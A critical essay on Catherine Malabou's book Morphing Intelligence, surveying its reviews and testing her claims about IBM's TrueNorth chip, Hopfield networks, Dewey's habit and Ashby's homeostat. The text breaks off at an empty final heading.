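# Reception and criticism of Catherine Malabou's Morphing Intelligence

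## What the book argues and how the first reviews judged it

*Morphing Intelligence: From IQ Measurement to Artificial Brains* (2019), by the French philosopher Catherine Malabou, is a history of the concept of intelligence. When it came out, she taught at Kingston University in London and at the University of California, Irvine. She is best known for turning brain plasticity, an idea from neuroscience, into a philosophical concept.

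The book began as three talks that Malabou gave at Irvine in May 2015 for the Wellek Library Lectures, a yearly series in critical theory (p. xiii). Presses Universitaires de France published it in 2017 as *Métamorphoses de l'intelligence*. Its subtitle, a question about what to do with "their blue brain", adapts the title of her earlier book, *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, and refers to the Blue Brain Project, an attempt in Lausanne to simulate a brain on an IBM supercomputer. Columbia University Press published Carolyn Shread's English translation in February 2019, with a new subtitle and an added foreword and postscript. In the foreword, Shread asks what remains for a translator to do in the age of Google Translate. In the postscript, Malabou discusses the public fear of AI and admits that she had not taken its strength into account while writing the book (p. 146).

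### Three metamorphoses

Malabou starts with a dispute from around 1900, when psychologists began to measure intelligence and French philosophers, led by Henri Bergson, defended an "intellect" or "intuition" that no test could measure. She calls this defence a "protective shield", a term from Freud, and thinks it is obsolete (pp. 8-9). In her view, intelligence has no fixed nature to defend and consists only in its transformations (p. 139). She counts three of them in little more than a century and calls them metamorphoses (pp. 14-16).

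The earliest view of intelligence that Malabou describes treats it as genetic fate. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, argued in 1869 that genius was inborn. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their scale of intelligence in 1905 for a different purpose, to find the schoolchildren who needed help. Malabou grants the difference but holds that in both cases "judgment overrides observation" (p. 19). The work of these men and their successors led to the IQ score and "g", a single quantity of general intelligence, and eventually to a search for the gene behind it. Malabou thinks the Human Genome Project ended hopes of finding such a gene, since it found only about 30,000 human genes, some 13,000 more than a fruit fly has (p. 60). Her conclusion is a little hasty, because the low count is evidence against one gene for one ability but leaves open whether thousands of genetic variants,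 each with a tiny effect, together influence intelligence.

The next metamorphosis is epigenetic. Strictly, the word refers to chemical marks that switch genes on or off without changing the DNA sequence. Malabou's example is a group of mice that all carry the same version of a gene for fur colour. Some are brown, while others are yellow and prone to obesity and diabetes. The difference comes from a mark that silences the gene in the brown mice, and brown mothers seem able to pass this mark on (pp. 61-62). But Malabou also uses "epigenetic" for any development shaped by environment and history, and her main example is the brain. Early experience strengthens some connections between nerve cells and eliminates others, and experience continues to alter these connections throughout life (pp. 63-64).

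Malabou uses "plasticity" to mean the capacity to receive form, to give form and to reorganise after damage. In the brain, it means that neural connections change through experience. She finds the same idea in two authors who wrote before epigenetics was fashionable. The psychologist Jean Piaget described intelligence as a search for an equilibrium that never comes to rest (pp. 68-69), and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described it as a natural capacity to acquire "non-natural, arbitrary capacities" (p. 58).

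Malabou then applies the word "epigenetic" to machines. With chips that imitate synapses, she writes, artificial intelligence "has experienced its own epigenetic revolution" (p. 86). A chip has no DNA and no genes to silence, so the word applies only in its loosest sense of change through use. Malabou wavers over how much she is claiming, calling the revolution in AI "analogous" to the one in biology on page 86 but "not simply an analogy" on page 87. Between these two statements, she offers mostly a forecast by the AI researcher Luc Steels that his field will benefit most from evolutionary biology.

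The last metamorphosis, "still to come" (p. 15), is the age of automatism. An automatism is a process that runs by itself, and Malabou plays on two senses of that: involuntary repetition, as in a reflex, and spontaneous self-movement, which the Greek *automatos* can also mean (p. 100). She draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey, for whom a habit is an old answer to an old problem. Intelligence begins when the answer no longer fits, and it is itself a habit, the habit of solving problems (pp. 103-104). If that is right, a routine can interrupt itself without ceasing to be automatic (p. 108), and running by itself is no longer a reason to deny that a machine is intelligent, since much of the brain runs by itself too.

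Malabou draws lessons from this for schools and democracy. Like Dewey, she wants both to be cooperative and experimental. But she concedes that the age of automatism may turn out to be "a barely disguised version" of the age of genetic fate (p. 144).

The book's use of "cybernetics" can mislead a newcomer. The word properly means the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, but Bruce Clarke (2021) notes in *Cybernetics, Intelligence, and Cosmotechnics* that the book uses it as shorthand for the kind of AI engineering that tries to simulate the brain's changing connections.

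### The retraction

*What Should We Do with Our Brain?* appeared in French in 2004 and in English in 2008. In it, Malabou argued that machines might be flexible but only living brains were plastic, so comparing the brain to a computer had "had its day" (p. 90), a phrase she now quotes against herself.

Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, who reviewed *Morphing Intelligence* for the Indian news site The Wire, recalls that plasticity in Malabou's earlier book was also "an agency of disobedience to every constituted form". A brain that can give itself form can refuse the form that others give it, and Malabou had hoped to base a new idea of freedom on that biological fact (p. 82).

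Malabou retracts the argument of her earlier book in unusually plain terms. The preface describes *Morphing Intelligence* as a critique of that book (p. xvii). She calls its conclusions "wrongheaded" (p. 82) and "miles from the truth" (p. 90), and writes, "I was indeed mistaken" (p. 113). She still holds that the brain is plastic and that genes leave much of its form undecided, but no longer that only the brain is plastic.

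Malabou gives two reasons, thirty pages apart, and they are different in kind. One is a piece of news: an article about TrueNorth, an IBM processor with circuits modelled on neurons and synapses, which persuaded her that hardware could now be plastic as well (p. 83). Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, gave her "the same shock" (p. 92), though a film can hardly count as evidence of what machines do. At this point she is unhappy about it all, "at a loss, full of regret" (p. 95). (She also writes that the need for revision showed itself "shortly after" the earlier book came out. By her own dating the chip arrived in 2013, nine years after the French edition.)

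Malabou was also persuaded by an argument. She credits the historian David Bates with "enabling my conversion" (p. 113) through an article on the early theorists of computing and their interest in machines that could break down and reorganise themselves. In it, Bates names Malabou as a leading defender of the view she was about to give up (p. 114). After reading Bates, she no longer regrets her error and finds that it "opens up new perspectives".

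Malabou conflates the question of whether TrueNorth is plastic with Bates's point about what automatic processes can do in principle, and most of her reviewers have followed her. The question concerns one piece of hardware, and answering it would neither prove nor refute Bates's point.

### The first verdicts

The earliest and harshest review of the English edition was an unsigned one in Publishers Weekly, dated 19 November 2018, three months before publication. It called *Morphing Intelligence* "directionless and unprovocative". The reviewer complained that the book quoted heavily from thinkers such as Foucault and Piaget, made vague and hasty proposals for education, and offered "very little new insight".

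Some of this criticism is fair. Much of the book is commentary on other people, and the last chapter wanders through a second film, online courses and a dispute about atonal music at the Collège de France. Clarke, who is friendlier, also remarks that much of the book glosses earlier figures, and attributes this to the lecture format. In France, Tristan Fournier's *Intelligence, Still Artificial* (2018) treated the same trait as a strength, finding the book more interesting for its "immense amount of reading" and patient history of the concept of intelligence than for the position Malabou takes.

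But the Publishers Weekly reviewer also read carelessly. The reviewer quotes Malabou's description of intelligence as a set of "exposed, fragile, open, and contingent" dispositions to show that she equates human with artificial intelligence. The quoted sentence ends a passage on the evolution of the brain (p. 81), before she begins discussing AI. The review presents the "neurohumanities", a fusion of neuroscience with the study of literature and art, as one of her reforms. She does want researchers in the two fields to talk to each other, but she spends most of her pages on the subject warning that the fusion can reduce a text to brain data or enforce norms of taste (pp. 132-137). The reviewer also mistakenly criticizes her as a "neuroscientist".

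Library Journal's review of *Morphing Intelligence*, a notice for librarians deciding what to buy, is milder. It summarises the three stages, judges the book "not for novice readers" and recommends it to people interested in the philosophy of mind. That label might mislead some of them, since Malabou engages with Bergson, Piaget, Dewey and Bourdieu. The reviewer adds that Malabou wants philosophy to help determine the boundaries of artificial intelligence. This fits the postscript better than the lectures, where she calls any attempt to wall off the human from the technological "a dead end" (p. xviii).

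Neither trade review mentions that Malabou retracts her best-known thesis, which she argued in her earlier book, and that probably explains some of their coolness. To a reader who misses the retraction, the book is a short survey of ideas about intelligence, most of them other people's.

Siddiqi's review in The Wire is mostly about plasticity and Malabou's change of mind. Siddiqi agrees with the later Malabou that the old opposition between brain and computer was "both forced and false". The review opens with IQ, heredity and race, discussing the geneticist David Reich's 2018 argument that some differences between populations are biologically real, and *The Bell Curve*, the book on intelligence and class by Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein. Someone who read only those first paragraphs might think *Morphing Intelligence* was a contribution to that dispute.

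Siddiqi has two complaints. The first is that Malabou ends by urging people to be "creative otherwise" without making clear what that would involve, and Siddiqi suspects that Malabou does not quite know either. The second is that Malabou failed to foresee how far the Human Brain Project, the large European programme that grew out of Blue Brain, would fall short of its promise to simulate a whole brain. This second complaint is somewhat overstated, because Malabou knew of the doubts about the project. She reports the 2014 open letter in which nearly eight hundred neuroscientists attacked its cost and results (p. 94). But she then repeats a French magazine's report that the project had "made a new start", and gives 2023 as the due date for a simulated human brain without questioning it.

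The warmest praise came from people close to the book. The endorsements, reproduced by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika, are by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, Bates, and the philosopher Adrian Johnston. Hayles found the book "historically grounded, philosophically astute", and Bates spoke of "spectacular results". Endorsements are meant to help sell books, and Bates was praising a conversion that his own article had brought about. Hayles later reviewed the book under the title "Morphing Malabou", which Hayles's list of *Articles* dates to 2019 online. The printed version, Hayles (2020), in *Catherine Malabou. Morphing Intelligence*, takes up two pages of *Critical Inquiry*. Hayles, who had already endorsed the book, judged its conclusions "realistic yet hopeful" in the review.

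Malabou speaks of an "enthusiastic critical reception" in France (p. 145), but only eight reviews are easy to trace in any language. Four are by Hayles, Clarke, Fournier and Siddiqi, and two are trade notices. Marie-Luise Angerer's *Synaptic Chips, Non-Cognizers, and Wild Minds* (2019) is a German review from media studies that also covers books by Hayles and Steven Shaviro. Ekin Erkan's *Morphing Intelligence* (2020) is a long and admiring review in the theory journal *Chiasma*. Erkan calls the retraction "a profound admission", and Angerer reads the entire book as a U-turn.

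Nearly all of the academic reviewers came from literary studies, media studies and continental philosophy. Kingston University's record of *Morphing intelligence* files the book under "Computer science and informatics", yet none of the eight reviews appeared in a journal of computer science, neuroscience or chip design. Readers from the sciences might have caught small errors, such as dating the birth of eugenics to 1833, when Galton was eleven (p. 18), or calling *Nature* an American journal (p. 59). They would surely have looked closely at the synaptic chips, which Fournier credits with letting an AI system read its own source code and reprogram itself. The book attributes that ability to the future machines predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (p. 90), not to any chip Malabou describes.

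## Whether a synaptic chip has the plasticity of a brain

Malabou's argument about chips is short (pp. 83-91), and she leaves some of its steps for the reader to supply. The article that changed her mind had a headline saying that IBM's chip, TrueNorth, "mimics" the human brain, which she thinks is an understatement. A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell passes signals to another, and she writes that TrueNorth "is a synapse" (p. 83), not an imitation of one. She also claims that such chips have a "plastic" form of intelligence (p. 84) and that processors that adapt and transform themselves "already exist" (p. 88). If so, engineers can program plasticity (p. 91), and plasticity no longer distinguishes the brain from the machine.

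Malabou has a good answer to the objection that nothing an engineer programs can be plastic. Genes program the brain's plasticity too, so a brain is "programmed not to be programmed" (p. 91). A chip's plasticity depends on whether it keeps changing itself after it is made. Whether TrueNorth does so is a factual question, which IBM's engineers had answered in print before her book came out.

### How TrueNorth works

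IBM developed the TrueNorth chip with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most computers keep memory and processor apart, a design that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and use much of their energy moving data between the two. TrueNorth puts small memories beside small processors. Frazzoli (2019), in *IBM's neuromorphic initiative keeps heading TrueNorth*, quotes the main description of the chip, from a 2014 paper in *Science* by IBM's Paul Merolla and colleagues. The chip has 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines and 256 artificial neurons, and a synapse wherever a line crosses a neuron.

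IBM's advertised totals follow from these figures. The chip's 4,096 cores have 256 neurons each, for a total of 1,048,576 neurons, and with 256 inputs per neuron it has 268,435,456 synapses. (IBM's "256 million" is the same number, counted in units of 1,048,576.) *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of neuromorphic engineering, puts the number of synapses in the human brain at between 100 trillion and a quadrillion, at least 370,000 times as many as the chip has.

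Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, explain what a single neuron does. It keeps a running total, V, and updates it about a thousand times a second:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \sum_i x_i(t)\,w_i + L$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if a pulse, or "spike", has just arrived on input line i, and 0 if not. $w_i$ is the strength of the synapse on that line, and L is a constant. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets. For example, if the threshold is 1, the total and L are both 0, and spikes arrive at three synapses with strengths of +1, +1 and −1, the total rises to 1 and the neuron fires. If one of the positive synapses had been switched off, the total would have stayed at 0 and the neuron would not have fired.

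V changes constantly while the chip runs, but the synaptic strengths stay fixed. Esser and colleagues worked them out beforehand on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for deep learning. Their training program ran batches of labelled examples through a network, measured its errors and adjusted every strength to reduce them. Strengths on the chip could only be −1, 0 or +1 in this scheme, so the program kept a finer hidden value for each synapse and rounded it. Other software then converted the trained network into a configuration file and loaded it onto the chip. A single chip correctly labelled 83.41% of the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, at 1,249 pictures a second, using about a fifth of a watt. The best comparable conventional network reached 91.73%.

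An earlier IBM method shows the division of labour even more clearly, because the chip had no part in the learning. In *Backpropagation for Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, Esser, Appuswamy and colleagues used a conventional computer to learn a probability for each synapse. They then set each synapse on or off by random draw and loaded the result onto the chip. By combining the outputs of 64 copies of one network, each drawn separately, the system recognised 99.42% of handwritten digits.

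Malabou writes that TrueNorth does not compare what it "sees" with "a preloaded database" but uses its own cores and memory, "just like a brain" (p. 85). She is right that the chip holds no photographs, but it is preloaded with connection strengths that another computer extracted from a database. Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, accordingly presents TrueNorth as an "inference engine". Engineers use "inference" to mean running a network that has already been trained.

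Malabou's own source, Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, implies that the chip did not yet have synaptic plasticity. She quotes him on page 85: "We envision augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity". He expected this to produce "a new generation" of computers that could learn in use. The passages she quotes also appear, nearly word for word, in Modha's *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), where he warns readers that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here".

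Malabou may have missed this because she confused two meanings of "efficiency". She writes that synaptic chips "can modify the efficiency of their neuronal cores", and her evidence is that the cores work independently and stop when idle (p. 84). When neuroscientists speak of the efficiency, or efficacy, of a synapse, they mean the strength of the connection, which is what plasticity alters. But a core that stops when idle only saves electricity.

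She also treats the chip's timing as significant, quoting Modha's remark that it has "no clock" (p. 85) and saying that its cores can follow "separate temporalities" (p. 84). Yet the *Science* paper, as Frazzoli quotes it, describes "a global 1-kHz clock" that sets the millisecond steps for the neurons. Modha probably meant that the chip lacks the fast master clock of an ordinary processor, since the same post describes the circuits as partly synchronous.

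TrueNorth has only one of the capacities that make up plasticity in Malabou's sense, the capacity to receive form. Engineers can load it with any network that fits, but it cannot alter that network by itself. Malabou notes that the chip keeps running when some cores fail (pp. 83-84), but the surviving cores cannot learn the work of the lost ones. In the terms of her earlier book, the chip is flexible but not plastic, even though it led her to give up that distinction.

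There were better examples of plastic chips. In 2011 IBM announced two small prototype cores, one of which had 65,536 "learning synapses", according to the company text in Engadget's *IBM's cognitive computing chip functions like a human brain, heralds our demise* (2011). Malabou mentions IBM's 2011 chip only as a forerunner with "just one synaptic core" (p. 83). *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017) lists a 2007 conference paper about an even earlier chip, with "configurable plastic synapses". If a plastic chip is enough to refute *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, the book was already refuted in 2007, a year before it appeared in English.

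Angerer repeats the sentence "It is a synapse" without objecting. A footnote in the same review quotes German Wikipedia, which describes TrueNorth as a greatly simplified model of the neocortex. An online reference page called *TrueNorth* makes the same mistake as Malabou, crediting each core with 64K "plastic synapses". The evidence against that claim, and against Malabou's example, comes from IBM's papers rather than from a review.

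### Chips that do learn

A defender of Malabou can give up TrueNorth as an example and keep her conclusion, because one plastic machine is enough to refute her old thesis. Intel's Loihi chip, which Frazzoli dates to a paper of January 2018, is a strong candidate. Its cores can change the strengths of their synapses while the chip runs, following a rule that the user chooses. For example, the rule might strengthen a connection whenever the neuron on one side fires just before the neuron on the other. This on-chip learning arrived between the French and English editions of *Morphing Intelligence*.

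I don't think the fact that a person chose the rule defeats this reply, because evolution settled how a brain's synapses change, and nobody thinks the brain is less plastic for that. A critic can still say that Loihi is less plastic than a brain, which also grows new connections and removes old ones, but this difference of degree is not enough for the old thesis, which needed a difference of kind.

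In the postscript Malabou turns to memristors, which she calls microprocessors. They are in fact single components, like resistors, whose resistance depends on the past voltage and current (p. 147). This makes them more like synapses than anything in TrueNorth, since use lastingly changes the material itself. But whether a chip made of memristors learns depends on how engineers use it. They can let the resistances change as the chip works, or they can set them once, to strengths that another computer has calculated, and keep them fixed.

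Special hardware may matter less than Malabou thinks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had an ordinary IBM computer simulate the perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusted its own connection strengths in response to its errors. Malabou cannot consistently object that simulated plasticity isn't real plasticity, because she herself asks what is left of brain plasticity if a processor can "entirely" simulate it (p. 91). By that standard, a counterexample to her old thesis existed about half a century before she published it.

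### A network of four units

The postscript's other example is the recurrent neural network, whose units feed their outputs back to one another. Malabou writes that such networks produce their own parameters "while operating" and "are not preprogrammed; rather they produce their own rules" (p. 148). She illustrates this with the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, which stores patterns and can recover them from damaged copies. A version with four units is small enough to check by hand.

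Each unit is either +1 or −1, and the pattern to store is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The usual recipe sets the strength of the connection between two units by multiplying their values in the pattern. Units that agree get a connection of +1, units that disagree get −1, and no unit connects to itself:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
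| Unit 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the first value is corrupted, the network starts from (−1, −1, +1, −1). Updating a unit means multiplying each of the other units' values by the strength of its connection to that unit and adding the results. The unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. For unit 1 the sum is (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so it flips to +1, which restores the stored pattern. The sums for units 2, 3 and 4 are then −3, +3 and −3, which match the signs of their current values, so the network stops changing.

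The data, a single pattern, determined the six connection strengths. The designer fixed everything else: the number of units, the two values they can take, the formula for the strengths and the rule for updating the units. The strengths were set before the network began to run, and only the values of the units changed during recall, just as only V changes in a TrueNorth neuron. When Malabou writes "while operating", she confuses settling, which changes the values of the units, with learning, which changes the connection strengths.

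The mirror image of the stored pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1), is also a resting state, although nobody specified it. If two of the four values are wrong at the start, the network may end up there, depending on which unit updates first. This follows from the arithmetic, since reversing every value reverses every sum, but a designer might well not have expected it. In a large network, the data determine billions of connection strengths that no programmer could have written down, and the surprises are correspondingly greater. So Malabou has a point when she contrasts "intelligent" with "programmed" systems (p. 148), provided that "rules" means the connection strengths a network acquires in training and not the training procedure.

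### The forecasts

The plan was to simulate a human brain of 100 billion cells by 2023 (p. 94). By Malabou's account, the Blue Brain Project had reached one million cells in 2011, so the plan required a hundred-thousandfold increase in twelve years. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Siddiqi's complaint in The Wire was therefore justified as far as the outcome goes.

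Modha's 2014 post mentions a "human-scale" simulation with a hundred trillion synapses, as many as a person has, but its models of neurons were very simple and left out most of what a brain does. The simulation filled 96 racks of a supercomputer and ran 1,500 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took 25 minutes. Modha estimated that a machine able to keep pace would need 12 gigawatts, against 20 watts for a brain.

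Her expectations for neuromorphic hardware have not held up much better. She writes that synaptic chips "mark the end" of von Neumann's design (p. 84). In June 2017, the year of the French edition, IEEE Spectrum published *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. In it, Steve Furber, who heads the SpiNNaker project in Manchester, said there was "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which neuromorphic chips beat the alternative. William Dally of Nvidia, a competitor, called them "nowhere close on accuracy". According to Frazzoli, by 2019 TrueNorth had some 200 partners at more than 50 institutions, mostly universities, government laboratories and corporate research centres.

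The large language models that followed were developed on GPUs. Olin-Ammentorp, in a paper revised in February 2026, grants that many recent advances in AI have no clear parallel in biology, and that the old argument from the brain's energy efficiency has weakened. A person speaking 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules a word, and language models on current Nvidia processors use less. They do so only when they handle many requests at once, because fetching the model's weights from memory takes so much energy. The problem with von Neumann's design is thus as real as Malabou supposed, but the design is still in use.

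Olin-Ammentorp advises neuromorphic engineers to stop competing over more efficient arithmetic and work on things like denser memory and learning in place. Malabou thought learning in place had arrived with TrueNorth, but more than a decade later, a sympathetic specialist still lists it among the field's opportunities. This gives some support to Fournier's charge that Malabou trusts the promises made about AI too readily.

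One forecast that has held up well is Malabou's claim, taken from Kurzweil, that machines will rewrite their own code (p. 90). By late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code that goes into building their successors. However, they do this on conventional processors, and they mostly rewrite the software around a model or the software that will train the next one. A running model does not normally edit its own connections. In the passage Malabou quotes, Kurzweil compares self-rewriting machines to biotechnology and changes to our genes. That comparison seems more accurate than her gloss, "epigenetic (self-)manipulation", because the changes appear mainly in the next generation of models.

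### Deep learning without the chips

Malabou would have had a better case if she had left out TrueNorth and argued from deep learning alone. Training does to an artificial network roughly what she says early experience does to a brain. It strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network can do things that nobody explicitly told it how to do. A machine can therefore acquire its form through experience, as living tissue does.

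But most models stop learning in this sense when their developers release them. The strengths stay fixed and are the same for every user. A language model can still pick up a new word or rule during a conversation and apply it sensibly, which TrueNorth could not do with its pictures. The model loses what it picked up when the conversation ends, unless other software has saved it as text for the model to read next time. Olin-Ammentorp points out that brains have no separate phases for training and use.

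So deep learning supports Malabou's retraction but not her picture of machines that keep remaking themselves as they work. Part of the obstacle is the energy that training requires. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with ten billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, which is about 22 megawatt-hours at 100 watts. If developers find an energy-efficient and reliable way to let released models keep learning, her stronger claim could come true on ordinary GPUs, without a synaptic chip.

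## Whether brain and machine share one kind of intelligence

Malabou's second reason for changing her mind, given in her last chapter, is that intelligence is itself an automatism, one "able to interrupt its own routine" while remaining automatic (p. 108). From this argument, which does not depend on any chip, she concludes that brain and computer have a "structural identity" (p. 113).

### Habit and its interruption

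The argument starts from Dewey's account of what people do when a habit stops working. Malabou lists his five steps of inquiry: sensing a problem, locating and defining it, suggesting a solution, developing the suggestion by reasoning, and testing it by observation and experiment (p. 102). Suppose a baker moves to a new kitchen, and a recipe that has worked for years gives dense loaves. To inquire, the baker has to work out that the dough is at fault, guess that the room is too cold for the yeast, reason that a longer rise should help, and try it. If the bread improves, the longer rise becomes the new habit.

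Malabou introduces the word "automatism" herself. In the passages she quotes in this chapter, Dewey writes about habit, though Erkan speaks of "Dewey's automatism". In her key sentence, Malabou explains "routine" as rigid repetition and "automatism" as "an autonomous process" (p. 108). An intelligence that breaks a routine is thus no longer automatic in the sense of repeating rigidly, but it is still automatic in the sense of being autonomous.

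The distinction is coherent, but it shows only that running by itself does not disqualify a computer. Malabou's claim of "structural identity" also requires computers to be able to interrupt their own routines, and Dewey, if anything, makes that harder to show. His inquiry starts from a "disturbed, troubled" situation (p. 104), and a situation is troubled for somebody who has to live in it. When a bread machine makes a dense loaf, the machine itself is not in a troubled situation.

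Malabou explains how people step back from their habits by quoting a sentence about the nervous system, which lets an individual take "the attitude of the other toward himself" (p. 108). The sentence is by Dewey's friend George Herbert Mead, whom she does not name there. Mead thought that people learn to see themselves from outside by living with others. If so, the ability to interrupt a habit has a social history as well as a mechanism, and Malabou does not explain how a computer would acquire such a history.

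### What Bates argued

She takes the missing premise from Bates's *Automaticity, Plasticity, and the Deviant Origins of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which starts with the observation that plasticity no longer rules out comparing the brain to computers, because scientists now use computers to model plasticity too. Their models derive from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 idea that connections between neurons grow stronger with use.

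Bates then turns to the decades before the computer, when injured brains fascinated researchers. Karl Lashley cut pieces out of animals' brains and found that the animals could often still run mazes they had learned. William James had called a damaged brain "virtually a new machine", which behaves abnormally at first and then slowly returns to normal. According to Bates, some founders of computing wanted machines that could recover in the same way. In a passage that Malabou takes from Bates, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby reasons that a break changes a machine's organisation and so gives it "fresh chances of moving to a new equilibrium" (p. 117).

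Bates writes a history of what people hoped to build, and Malabou treats it as evidence about what machines are. He writes that a computer can, "it is thought", rigorously model the plastic brain. Malabou includes "it is thought" when she quotes him, but introduces the quotation as proof that the brain is "perfectly describable in computational terms" (p. 115). Bates also has a different aim from Malabou's, and hopes to find grounds in the history of automatic machines for resisting "the total automatization of human thinking". Malabou quotes his call for resistance but applies it to automatism's resistance to itself.

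The sentence she takes from Bates's conclusion supports her even less. "Our digital brains", he writes, will show genuine plasticity "only when they rediscover the power of interrupting their own automaticity" (p. 118), and he does not report that anything has met this condition. He also seems to mean human brains, since he describes them as "increasingly formed by repeated interactions with our digital prostheses", which would make the sentence a warning about people and their devices. Malabou comments that the power of interruption is "inscribed within automatism", as if the condition had been met all along.

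Malabou also misquotes Alan Turing. She quotes him as writing that we might expect a machine to be infallible and "can also expect it to be intelligent" (p. 117). In a 1947 lecture, Turing said the opposite, that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The error weakens her case, because she has just argued that fallibility is what makes a machine intelligent. She then quotes Turing's later remark that intelligence departs from the disciplined behaviour of computation, but leaves out his qualification that the departure is "a rather slight one". Erkan quotes the same remark and replaces those words with an ellipsis. In a line of the *Critical Inquiry* review that Akademika reproduces, Hayles calls Malabou's research "carefully articulated", but that description is hard to apply to these pages.

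Bates, the historian whom Malabou thanks for her conversion, has not drawn her conclusion and still distinguishes human minds from current AI. Interruption and spontaneity still appear as themes in the chapter titles of his *An Artificial History of Natural Intelligence* (2024). In Entitled Opinions' *The Artificiality of Natural Intelligence with David Bates*, a radio conversation recorded shortly before the book came out, he said that attempts to imitate the mind keep failing because they ignore its capacity for "self disruption". He compared knowledge to a mapped territory. A traveller who takes a wrong road makes an error that the map can correct, but people can also leave the map altogether, and Bates thinks this "errancy" is fundamental to the human mind.

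### A machine that interrupts itself

Malabou could have made a stronger case from a machine that Ashby actually built. His homeostat, finished in 1948, had four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the other three. As long as the magnets stayed near the centre, the wiring stayed the same. If a magnet swung too far, a switch on that unit moved to another of its 25 settings, and kept moving every few seconds until the whole system settled. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the homeostat would usually settle into a new arrangement that worked.

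The homeostat fits Malabou's definition almost word for word, since it interrupts its own routine while remaining automatic. It also answers part of an objection that Malabou quotes from the philosopher of biology Georges Canguilhem, who held that a machine cannot repair itself and that "there is no mechanical pathology" (p. 117). Yet hardly anyone would call the homeostat intelligent. It tries settings blindly and keeps no record of what worked last time, whereas Dewey's inquirer draws on past experience. Ashby also decided how far a magnet could swing before the machine counted as disturbed. Part of Canguilhem's objection therefore survives, because a machine is broken by the standard of whoever wanted it to work, while a sick animal is worse off by its own.

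If interrupting a routine is enough for structural identity, Ashby's homeostat, a device built with magnets, had it in 1948, and Malabou's claim is true but uninformative. If the claim requires inquiry in Dewey's full sense, Malabou had no example of a machine that could do it. Today's AI agents come much closer. An agent whose program crashes can look for the cause, form a hypothesis, work out a repair and test it, drawing on a large number of earlier solutions, and an observer could match its work to Dewey's five steps. These systems make Malabou's thesis more plausible than anything she cites for it, but they do not settle whether a crashed program is ever a problem for the agent itself or only for the person who set the task.

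### Identity and "a difference in nature"

In the postscript, dated April 2018, Malabou seems to take back the identity she had asserted. She writes that the more the artificial imitates the biological, the more it reveals "their incommensurability", and she calls the difference between the two brains "a difference in nature", no longer one of degree (p. 150). She also says that neuromorphic computers break away from "any isomorphism with the human brain" (pp. 149-150). Isomorphism means sameness of structure, so on the plainest reading this contradicts "structural identity". She later imagines a community with machines "even when we share nothing in common with them" (p. 161). Yet she insists that her main idea about natural and artificial intelligence "remains unaltered" (p. 151).

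Malabou bases her new view on the speed at which algorithms calculate, but a difference in speed is clearly a difference of degree. She adds that algorithms also take part in artistic creation and improvisation, which would make them more like people.

The two positions can be reconciled if both are weakened. Birds and airliners stay up by the same aerodynamics, though they differ greatly in other ways. Brains and computers might likewise share a principle of organisation, a process that can interrupt and rearrange itself, but use it very differently. "Structural identity" would then mean only that they share this principle, and the "difference in nature" would be a difference in materials and abilities. This view is reasonable but less striking than either of Malabou's formulas.

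Malabou might refuse the compromise. She describes the dispute between those who see brain and machine as opposites and those who see a structural identity between them, then writes that "it is not a matter of choosing" (p. 118). She considers the relation dialectical, meaning that each side depends on its tension with the other, and no decision can end that tension. But then no fact about brains or machines could count against her view. This fits badly with her retraction, which she made because a news story about a chip seemed to prove her wrong.

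Clarke suggests that the identity matters to Malabou because of "a sort of vitalist monism akin to Bergson's", the view that a single life runs through everything that thinks. Bergson believed that intelligence is born of life but cannot understand it. In Clarke's reading, Malabou reverses this judgement and makes intelligence the means by which life passes into computers. Two passages support this reading. Malabou calls the simulation of life a "third type of life" (p. xvii), and she ends her conclusion with "There is one life only" (p. 144). If she starts from this monism, she doesn't need Dewey or Bates to establish the kinship of brain and machine, but the same reasoning extends that kinship to every machine, including those that can neither learn nor interrupt themselves.

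Clarke reviews Malabou together with Yuk Hui's *Recursivity and Contingency*, a philosophical history that traces cybernetics back to Kant and German idealism. Hui distinguishes two kinds of cybernetics. One reduces organisms to feedback systems and imitates them by calculation, while the other allows for contingency, meaning what no calculation has foreseen. Clarke complains that Malabou uses "cybernetics" as shorthand for AI engineering. This is a fair criticism of her pages on chips, but less fair of those on Ashby, whose interest in machines that break and reorganise seems closer to Hui's second kind. Hui's distinction would have helped Malabou, because her argument needs machines of the second kind and few of her examples go beyond the first.

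### Calculation and the improbable

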